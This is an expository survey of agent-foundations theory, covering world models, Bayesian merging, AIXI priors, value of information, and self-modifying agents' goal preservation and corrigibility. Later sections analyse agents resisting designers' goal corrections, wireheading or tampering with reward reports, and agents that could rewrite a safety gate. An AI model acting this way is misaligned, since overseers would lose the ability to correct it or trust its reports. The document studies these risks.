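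Nayebi measures a real agent's mistakes by regret, the shortfall from the best possible success rate as a fraction of that rate. If the better bet wins 80% of the time and the worse bet 20%, an agent that picks the worse bet 10% of the time wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80 = 7.5%. A wrong bet adds little regret when the odds are nearly even and a lot when they are lopsided, so an agent with low regret must usually pick the better bet when the odds are lopsided.

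Nayebi's theorem limits the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agent's bets:

average error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), for any γ between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 1/4, c is 0.67 and t is 1.73. An agent with an average regret of 2% then has an average error of at most about 0.20 when n = 100, and 0.05 when n = 10,000. When n = 1, the bound is greater than one and so doesn't constrain the error, which fits Nayebi's observation that success at one-step goals doesn't require an accurate model. This theorem requires only low average regret, whereas earlier work by Richens and colleagues required the agent to be competent at every goal.

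Averaging weakens the theorem in large worlds. In a world with 1,000 states, the probability of moving to any particular next state averages one in a thousand. An agent that always bets "at most k" needs no knowledge of that world, yet its average regret is at most about 0.1% when n is large. Average regret must be well below that level to guarantee that the agent has a useful model.

Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world. They bet on whether a given sequence of actions would lead to a given kind of observation. An agent with low regret must again bet correctly in most cases where one outcome is much more likely than the other, but its bets don't reveal the probabilities, since it makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To recover the probabilities, the examiner can let the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance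 of winning, and vary that chance. With K different tickets, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For a regret of 2% and ten tickets, this bound is 0.0425, or a typical error of about 0.2.

A further theorem shows that such agents need memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and 25% after the other. An agent that can't remember which history occurred must bet the same way after both. However it bets, its average regret over the two is at least a third.

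These results support a claim about what capable agents know. The twitching robot would fail the tests because it wouldn't use its model to bet, no matter how good the model was. But the examiner supplies every goal, and the theorems don't cover what an agent does when nobody gives it one. Two agents could bet perfectly in every test, and then one could gather resources when left alone while the other did nothing.

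## What Bayesian learning does and does not make agents agree on

Nayebi's theorems imply that agents able to win a wide range of bets must know much the same things about their world. They don't show that agents with different starting beliefs would end up agreeing. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 comes closest to guaranteeing such agreement, but its condition is hard to meet when the world contains other agents.

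### When two priors merge

Suppose two agents watch the same coin without knowing its bias, and it lands heads 30% of the time. The first initially considers every bias equally likely, so it predicts as if it had already seen one head and one tail. The second starts as if it had seen nine heads and one tail. Each adds the flips it observes to its starting counts and uses the fraction of heads as its probability that the next flip will be heads.

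| Flips seen | Heads seen | First agent's chance of heads | Second agent's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.300 | 0.306 |

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers every future event, not only the next flip. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents give to any one event:

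d(P, Q) = sup over events D of |P(D) − Q(D)|

Suppose two agents have priors P and Q, and every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Then, with probability one according to Q, the distance between the agents' updated beliefs shrinks to zero as they observe more. If the condition also holds in the other direction, each agent is certain that they will come to agree. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, the priors need to agree only on which events have probability zero.

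A third agent that considers only biases of 0.5 and 0.9 fails the condition. After 100 flips with 30 heads, the agent is almost certain that the coin is fair, and it keeps predicting heads with probability 0.5 forever.

The condition can also fail when both agents give every finite run of flips a positive probability. If one agent is certain that the bias is 0.50 and another that it is 0.51, they expect different long-run shares of heads, and neither will ever change its mind. Even the first agent in the table doesn't fully merge with the truth. Its predictions for the next flip become accurate, but it gives zero probability to the share of heads settling at exactly 0.3, because it spreads its belief over a continuous range. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging.

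An agent meets the condition if it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight w. Its probability for any sequence of observations is then at least w times the true probability, so its total log loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of someone who knew the truth. For a weight of one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits, however long the sequence.

None of this affects what the agents want, because Bayes' rule doesn't involve utilities.

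### Learning while acting

The coin agents only watch, but an agent that acts also affects which evidence it gets. The standard model of an ideal learner that acts is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its prior covers every computable environment, meaning every rule a computer could use to generate observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

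The usual prior gives environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much weight. Shane Legg and Hutter defended this preference for simplicity in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

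They used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds one. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Deep Blue, which only plays chess, scores very low because describing chess takes a fairly long program. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, since K isn't computable.

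*Universal Intelligence* claims that its measure of intelligence depends on no subjective criteria, but concedes that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments the way the measure does.

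Legg and Hutter's optimism had some basis. One universal computer can imitate another by running a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. For an agent that only predicts, this limits how many extra mistakes the change can cause. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

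### A prior that evidence never corrects

Their proof starts with any computable policy π and an ordinary prior ξ over environments. They add an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, for some small ε. (Weights in this theory may add up to less than one.)

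While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the probability of 1/(1 + ε) that the agent gives ν. Departing from π has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore sticks to π as long as π's expected value under ξ exceeds ε.

Suppose π is to open the left door every day in the game with the kettle and the bicycle. The left door is worth 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a generous host the right door is really worth 0.8. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that opening the right door once would leave it with nothing from then on, so it values that door at no more than 0.0099 and always opens the left one. The short-sighted agent described earlier might try the right door if it were more patient, but AIXI avoids that door even after taking into account everything it might learn by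 exploring.

This is consistent with the merging theorem. The agent gives the truth some probability, and it learns to predict the results of opening the left door. It keeps its false belief about the right door because it never collects evidence about that door. Two AIXI agents with the same rewards can therefore behave differently for ever in identical worlds. With a prior of this kind, AIXI might correctly predict only every third bit of a sequence, while random guessing would get half right.

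Leike and Hutter draw three consequences for the intelligence measure:

- An AIXI agent built with one prior can score as close as you like to the minimum when judged by another.
- For any AIXI agent, some prior gives it a score near zero while other policies score near one.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as you like to the top score under some prior.

So the measure isn't objective until somebody justifies a choice of reference machine. Allowing only machines that can imitate a standard one with a short program, and vice versa, may not exclude the bad machine. For ε = 0.01, about 7 bits are enough to make the bad machine imitate the good one. The program for the other direction can also be short, because its length depends largely on how hard π is to describe, and "do nothing" is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter add that this restriction only moves the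 problem to the choice of the standard machine.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a prior under which AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, never acts.

Forcing the agent to explore can remove the dependence on the prior. The BayesExp algorithm approaches optimal rewards on average over time in every computable environment. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action matters any more. In MDPs where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, however, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead does learn to act optimally.

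### Whether an agent would keep its way of learning

An agent might want to stop learning, or to learn by a rule other than Bayes'. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information never lowers expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates it with a bet that gains a dollar if a racehorse wins and loses a dollar if it doesn't. A tipster offers a free forecast. Suppose the agent thinks the tipster is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70% chance of winning if the tipster predicts a win and a 10% chance if the tipster predicts a loss. The table shows the expected profit after each forecast multiplied by the probability of that forecast.

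| | Tipster predicts a win | Tipster predicts a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +$0.20 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose after hearing the forecast | +$0.20 | $0 | +$0.20 |

Without the tip, the agent has to choose one of the first two rows, and the better total is zero. With the tip, it can take the better entry in each column. In general, if g(e, a) is the entry for news e and act a, then:

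Σ over e of [max over a of g(e, a)] ≥ max over a of [Σ over e of g(e, a)]

The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the agent learns. Otherwise the information has positive value, provided the agent thinks each thing it might learn is possible.

The same inequality supports Bayes' rule against other ways of learning. Any other rule also leads to some act after each item of news, and no act can beat the best entry in the column for that item. An agent choosing how its successor should learn would therefore find no rule better than updating its own prior by Bayes' rule. But it judges by that prior, so an agent with a dogmatic prior also approves of its way of learning. Such an agent would also accept news about the right door if it could get it without losing anything, but it refuses to open the door because it thinks it would lose everything by getting the news that way.

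Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the theorem's assumptions. Making the observation must not change the options or the facts that matter, which rules out striking a match to see whether it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The proof uses a decision theory in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent may prefer not to learn something.

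Ahmed and Salow challenge another assumption, that the possible items of news never overlap. They imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, they can narrow it to 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, two of the three remaining positions are odd. Suppose bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Without looking, the person declines both. After looking, they give the wrong answer a 67% probability, so they always buy the losing bet.

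The example requires that people can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Otherwise, someone whose evidence leaves only 52, 53 and 54 open could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that this requirement is disputed, but argue that a supposedly obvious principle shouldn't depend on whether it holds. The problem wouldn't arise for an agent that records a definite reading from a noisy instrument and updates on having got that reading. The theorem also needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs.

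### Bets spread over time

The Dutch book described earlier exploits beliefs held at one moment. A later version, due to the philosopher David Lewis, exploits an agent that plans to update by a rule other than Bayes'. In the door game, the chance of a bicycle today is 0.68 if yesterday's contestant found one. Suppose the agent plans to overreact to that news and move to 0.80. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer three trades:

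1. Before the news, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for £68 that pays £100 if there is a bicycle today. They cancel the sale if yesterday's contestant found nothing.
2. Also before the news, the agent pays £6 for a ticket that returns £12 if yesterday's contestant found a bicycle. The agent thinks this has an even chance.
3. If yesterday's contestant did find a bicycle, the agent buys back the first ticket for £80.

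| | Contestant found a bicycle | Contestant found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket, sold and bought back | −£12 | £0 |
| Second ticket | +£6 | −£6 |
| Total | −£6 | −£6 |

Each trade looks fair to the agent at the time, but the agent loses £6 either way. If it planned to underreact, the bookmaker could reverse the trades. Besides the assumptions of the earlier Dutch book, the argument assumes that the agent has a settled plan for updating and that the bookmaker knows it. An agent that foresees all three trades can refuse the first. If an agent has no fixed rule for updating, the bookmaker can't know in advance which trades to offer.

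In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar argument to defend a principle he called reflection:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

The agent must trust its later beliefs, so its present probability equals the average of the later probabilities it expects. A Bayesian in the door game presently believes 0.50 and expects to move to 0.68 or 0.32 with equal chances, which also average 0.50. The agent that overreacts expects 0.80 or 0.32, which average 0.56 rather than 0.50.

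Reflection is unreasonable when the agent expects its beliefs to change for a bad reason. Someone who knows what they had for dinner tonight but expects to forget it within a year shouldn't become less sure now. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A bookmaker could profit from the prisoner's future beliefs, but that is no reason for the prisoner to adopt them now.

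For Skyrms, an agent regards a coming change in its beliefs as learning when the change meets a condition of the same form as reflection. He shows that this condition, with the other assumptions about acts and states, is enough for Good's theorem to hold, however the change comes about. So an agent has reason to accept a belief change that it expects to satisfy reflection, and may have reason to resist one that it doesn't.

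### A prior that contains its owner

AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If the host were another AIXI that placed the bicycle according to what it expected the contestant to do, the true environment would lie outside the contestant's prior, so the merging theorem would give no guarantee.

Simpler agents face a similar problem. Suppose the host and the contestant each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out its best policy given that list. If the contestant's best policy isn't on the host's list, we can add it. But this changes the host's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may not be on the contestant's list. Adding that policy may change the contestant's best policy again. Each agent's best response to its own list therefore has to be on the other's list from the start.

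In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game give positive probability to one another's actual strategies, a condition they called a "grain of truth", they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until some set round, or for ever, and defect permanently once anyone has defected. A player who expects the other to defect in round 20 may do best by defecting in round 19, which is also one of these strategies.

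Several impossibility results suggested that no large class of strategies could work. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) found one by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself uses the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of its two possible outputs is more likely, then gives the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle picks an answer at random with equal chances. The program is then equally likely to give either output, which avoids the contradiction.

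Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, gave a fuller solution, with a class that contains every computable strategy and best responses to priors over the class. They proved that Bayesian players who know the game come close to equilibrium play. Players who don't know the game need to explore more, which they can do by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting as if it were true.

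All the players must share the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but can't compute how close the approximation is. The result also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. For patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating under threat of retaliation.

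### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own choices as coming from outside the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make the agent part of the world it predicts. The agent's hypotheses, called "universes", assign probabilities to its actions as well as its observations. The agent updates on both, so its own choice can be evidence about similar agents.

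An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about another agent's choice can act differently from one that doesn't. Suppose two players in a single prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will choose as it does expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. It would do the same for any chance above 5/7. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects more from defecting. The first agent follows evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt partly because it allows this cooperation. Their choice is disputed, and the theorems don't show which theory is right.

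If the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions of both its own actions and its observations converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a group of such agents approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. To show that suitable priors exist, they extend the reflective-oracle approach and construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict programs that use it to make predictions. (Logical induction takes another approach to reasoning about oneself.)

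They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. An agent with this prior therefore expects some similarity before it has met any other agents, and how much it expects depends on the reference machine.

The equilibrium is subjective because the agents learn to predict what happens when they act as they do, but can remain wrong about actions they never take. Meulemans and colleagues need extra conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium that is objectively best for each of them. Without those conditions, agents could predict one another perfectly while each avoids a better policy because it believes in a threat that doesn't exist.

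## Whether an agent would choose to change its own goals

Omohundro argues that an agent considering whether to replace its utility function must use its current function to compare the futures with and without the change. After the change, it would act to satisfy the new function, which would usually do less for the current one, so it refuses. Keeping the goal is a means to achieving it. Similarly, an agent that chooses how its successor should learn judges the options by its current prior.

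Suppose the agent now plays the game with the two doors every day, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for a kettle and 1 for a bicycle. The left door is worth 0.54 a day and the right door 0.50. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so opening the left door every day is worth 5.4. One day the agent finds a switch that would replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to every outcome, and no function is easier to satisfy. With the new function, the agent would have no reason to open a door, so suppose it would stay in the hall and get nothing from the next day on.

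The future after the swap is worth 10 by the new function but only today's 0.54 by the present one. Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent uses the present function, but that depends on how its designers defined the value of the future.

### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action determines both what it does in the world and which policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, so a guarantee for this agent also covers less capable ones. In the model, ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy already specifies a response to every possible history.

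The paper compares three definitions of value, each of which adds up the expected utilities of all future days, discounted by γ. The definitions differ in the utility function used to evaluate each day and the policy the agent expects to be following on that day.

| Type of agent | Function that judges a day | Policy expected on that day | Keep | Swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it adopts that day | Its present policy | 5.4 | 10 | Swap |
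| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | 5.4 | 5.4 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will really have | 5.4 | 0.54 | Keep |

A hedonistic agent always has an optimal plan that includes the swap, whatever its original goal. The constant function gives 1 every day, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can be worth more. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, because the new function gives every behaviour the same value. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers it can make its utility function always return 1 by typing a command into a faulty text interface. It then stops trying to win at chess. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep its perfect score, and it may be hard to stop.

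An ignorant agent leaves the effect of the swap out of its forecast. It therefore calculates the same value for two plans that differ only in the swap, and has no reason to make the swap or avoid it. It may damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock that wrecks its computer. Designers are likely to produce such agents if they assume that actions affect only the outside world.

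Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. High intelligence isn't enough to make an agent keep its goals, since a very intelligent hedonistic agent would just discover sooner how to change them.

### What the theorem guarantees

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved a version of the claim. To keep agents from feeding themselves false observations to get a high score, he proposed defining their utility over a learned model of the world instead of raw observations. Such an agent might still rewrite its utility function so that false observations satisfied it, so he asked whether it would choose to.

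In his model, a policy π responds to a history h with an action a′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. Its value is:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

where the last term averages over what the agent may observe after the action. Hibbard's Proposition 4 says that the optimal agent always chooses itself as the next policy. The proof is by contradiction. If handing over to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to do strictly better after some later observation. But the optimal agent already picks the best combination of action and next policy after every observation, so nothing can do better.

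The proposition assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The last assumption is similar to the rule followed by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The rule that an agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement would also stop an ignorant agent from ever changing, because it thinks every change makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues therefore objected that Hibbard had shown only that some optimal agent leaves itself alone. Another optimal agent might break ties differently and change itself.

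Their Theorem 16 drops the rule. It assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on which modifications it has made, and that its initial policy π₁ maximises realistic value. Then, for every time t and everything the agent may observe along the way:

Q₁(history, action chosen by π_t) = Q₁(history, action chosen by π₁)

Here π_t is the policy the agent has at time t, and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action according to the original utility function. However the agent has modified itself, its next action is exactly as good for the original goal as the action its original policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Switching to a policy that would act badly after some observation lowers expected value, so an agent that acts optimally at one step won't do it. Its policy at the next step is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to that policy.

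The theorem permits any change that leaves the agent no worse off by its original goal. The agent may speed up its code, double all its utilities, or change how it would respond to situations that it will never reach. The theorem would even permit the swap to the constant function if the agent then happened to keep opening the left door for ever. So it guarantees that the agent's behaviour is preserved, but not the goal as written in its program. It also doesn't guarantee that the information the goal depends on stays accurate. A realistic chess program that values reported wins won't rewrite its utility function, but it may still tamper with the chessboard software to make the software report wins.

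### When the present goal favours the change

The condition that beliefs and utilities don't depend on modifications excludes two kinds of case in which a realistic agent would change its goal.

In one case, the agent's goal refers to its own goals. Suppose the agent's present utility function also gives it 0.6 for every later day on which it has the constant function. The swap is then worth 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.94, which is more than 5.4, so the agent makes it. Omohundro gave the extreme example of an agent that values only the time during which its utility function is a constant zero. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a milder goal of this kind. Designers could also give an agent a goal that penalises every modification, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this would stop the agent from making harmless improvements.

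In the other case, somebody else can see the change and responds to it. Suppose the host can read the agent's program, and promises to leave a bicycle in the hall every day for any contestant who is equally happy with every outcome. The swap is now worth 0.54 + 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9.54, so the agent gives up its interest in bicycles in order to get them. Threats can work the same way, and an agent might adopt a vengeful goal to deter attackers who can see what it wants. Hibbard's condition that the environment can't read the program rules out such responses, but it is unrealistic for a program that runs on somebody else's computer.

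In both cases the agent judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro said it would, but the conclusion that it will refuse the change does not hold.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues say that, ideally, the agent would instead learn the effects of modifying itself. Until it has learned them, such an agent may change its goals by accident, as an ignorant agent would. An agent that relies on proof also has difficulty trusting a successor whose actions it can't predict. The argument takes the agent's desires as given, so it doesn't settle whether an agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to preserve them.

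### Small mistakes that compound

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem when an agent's choices can fall short of the best by some small amount ε, measured in total discounted utility. They proved that the expected loss from time t onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as:

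min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ that begins at time t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start tolerates a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at time t. The other term is the most that any agent can lose.

In a simple worst case, an agent can work, which earns 1 a day, or idle, which earns nothing. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a permitted error ε = 0.01, it may adopt a series of policies under which it works for 66 days and then idles for ever. Measured from the first day, this plan loses 0.9⁶⁶ × 10 = 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. Measured from day 67, it loses 10, the full value of working for ever.

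Tětek and colleagues found that other imperfections don't grow in this way. The table gives their worst-case bounds for γ = 0.9, where an agent can lose at most 10.

| Imperfection | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short by up to 0.01 in total value | 0.01 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Daily utilities are wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities of events are wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

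The errors in the three rows have different units, so only the trend within each row matters. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong goal won't accept changes that look worse by that goal, so its error stays the same. An agent that discounts the future too steeply doesn't deteriorate over time either. When ε is zero, the growing term disappears, leaving the result of Everitt and colleagues, though Tětek and colleagues say that it holds only "almost surely" (with probability one). This qualification makes no difference if the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, as both papers assume.

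Tětek and colleagues call the deterioration "exponential", which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. If the designers really care about each day 0.9 times as much as the day before (γ = 0.9), they lose less than 0.01 in total from a collapse on day 67. The collapse matters if they actually care about day 67 as much as day 1 and chose γ for convenience, because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, lowering γ makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose everything by day 6.

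The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that such an agent keeps its errors below ε in every situation, including on day 67. Without that assumption, a fixed policy could also plan to idle from day 67. The assumption is plausible if the same decision procedure chooses every action, and self-modification is dangerous because it can replace that procedure. The bound is for the worst case, and the model includes nobody who corrects the agent. The bound shows that near-perfect optimisation doesn't guarantee near-perfect goal stability, but it doesn't predict how fast a typical agent would drift.

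### Changes that make later learning harder

An agent can also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A set of prediction rules is PAC learnable if some number of examples is enough, however the data are distributed, to find with high probability a rule nearly as accurate as the best in the set.

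Whether this is possible depends on the set's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes from k upwards" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can't label 3 as "yes" and 5 as "no". A set with an infinite VC dimension can fit any labels on some samples of every size, so a perfect fit to past data guarantees nothing about new data.

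*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, published in 2026, states that learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a limit on the VC dimension of all the rules the agent could reach, taken together. The 2025 version applied the limit to each set of rules the agent might adopt, which isn't quite right. If an agent considers only one rule at a time, each set has a VC dimension of zero, but the agent can still fit anything if it can move to any rule after seeing the data.

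The condition covers changes to the agent's set of rules, its architecture and the procedure it uses to approve changes. Changing only the training algorithm can't make a set of rules with infinite VC dimension learnable. Changing the hardware usually doesn't affect learnability, although moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable set unlearnable.

Wang and colleagues then show how an agent could choose to cross the limit. Their agent accepts any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility. That utility includes a bonus for greater capacity and never falls when the agent's rules fit the existing data better. If the agent can always add capacity without worsening the fit, it will keep doing so indefinitely and lose the guarantee of learnability.

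The bonus is a strong assumption, since it directly rewards the agent for the behaviour that causes the problem. Without it, the paper shows only that an agent may cross the limit if nothing stops it. The agent also considers only its immediate utility, so it isn't realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A realistic agent that wanted accurate predictions would count its own later mistakes against the change.

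The proposed safeguard, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if the new rules stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance and the error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required improvement. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error must fall by 0.05, and the true error then very probably falls by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the lowest error possible within the limit is 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

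In an experiment in the 2025 version, a policy that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one with a capacity limit. In another, where the set of rules stayed fixed but the agent could change how it trained, stopping after a preset amount of training kept test loss closer to training loss than continuing did. The 2026 version omits these experiments, which were the main evidence for the reply to an obvious objection, that modern neural networks often predict well despite having far more capacity than this theory recommends. Wang and colleagues answered that the risk accumulates over hundreds of changes, even if one large network does well. That may be true, but the theorem shows only that the agent loses a guarantee covering every possible distribution of data, not that it will predict badly on the data it meets.

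A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), applies the idea to human correction. An agent also has to learn from human feedback, so one that has damaged its ability to learn may stop responding to it. The paper concludes that safety work on self-improving agents should aim to keep them both teachable and well behaved.

The 2026 version of Two-Gate says that its guarantee holds only if the agent can't change the gate, or if every permitted change to the gate preserves the same limit. If an agent can rewrite everything, the guarantee therefore depends on whether the agent's goals give it a reason to leave the gate alone.

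### Letting goals change within limits

The theorem for realistic agents is reassuring only if their original goal is good. If the designers made a mistake and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason it refuses the swap. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with such agents. They add that a realistic agent may switch off its own exploration, because trying apparently inferior actions lowers its expected utility.

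Learning a goal from people raises the same difficulty. Suppose an owner wants either a kettle (probability 0.6) or a bicycle (0.4), and will say which tomorrow. If the agent's utility function today is "get a kettle", and its designers plan to overwrite it with the owner's answer, the agent has a reason to prevent this, because an answer of "bicycle" would be a loss by its present goal. But if its goal from the start is "get whatever the owner turns out to want", listening raises its chance of success from 0.6 to 1. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about Daniel Dewey's proposal for an agent that weighs several possible utility functions by the evidence for each. A single utility function that never changes can achieve the same result. This works only if the designers correctly specify what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes, since the agent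 will protect that specification.

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tries to remove the agent's resistance by adding a layer that compensates it when authorised people change its goal. In the door game, the agent loses 5.4 − 0.54 = 4.86 from the swap by its present goal, so a bonus of 4.86 if they make the swap would leave it with no reason to stop them. Holtman also built a simulator to illustrate how such agents behave. They don't resist the change of goal, but they do have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer that makes them accept it, so a form of goal preservation remains. Holtman's proofs cover a large class of worlds that are not hostile, and he accepts that strong enough attackers could break the layer.

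In *Metagoals* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes letting an agent's goals evolve as long as something controls the pace. His "metagoals" are goals about how the agent's goal system may change. Some aim at stability and others at moderate change, and he favours a mixture that depends on the situation. The mathematics relies partly on the contraction mapping theorem, which implies that if a rule for revising goals always brings any two possible goals closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeated revision converges on the same goal from any starting point.

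For example, suppose the agent revises the kettle's utility from x to 0.5x + 0.4. Starting at 0.6, the utility moves to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, and approaches 0.8. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the first step of 0.1 is enough to calculate that the total change will never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. This bound doesn't hold if the steps don't shrink, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the end point is a better goal than the starting point. It is also hard to show that a complicated agent's revisions satisfy the theorem's condition.

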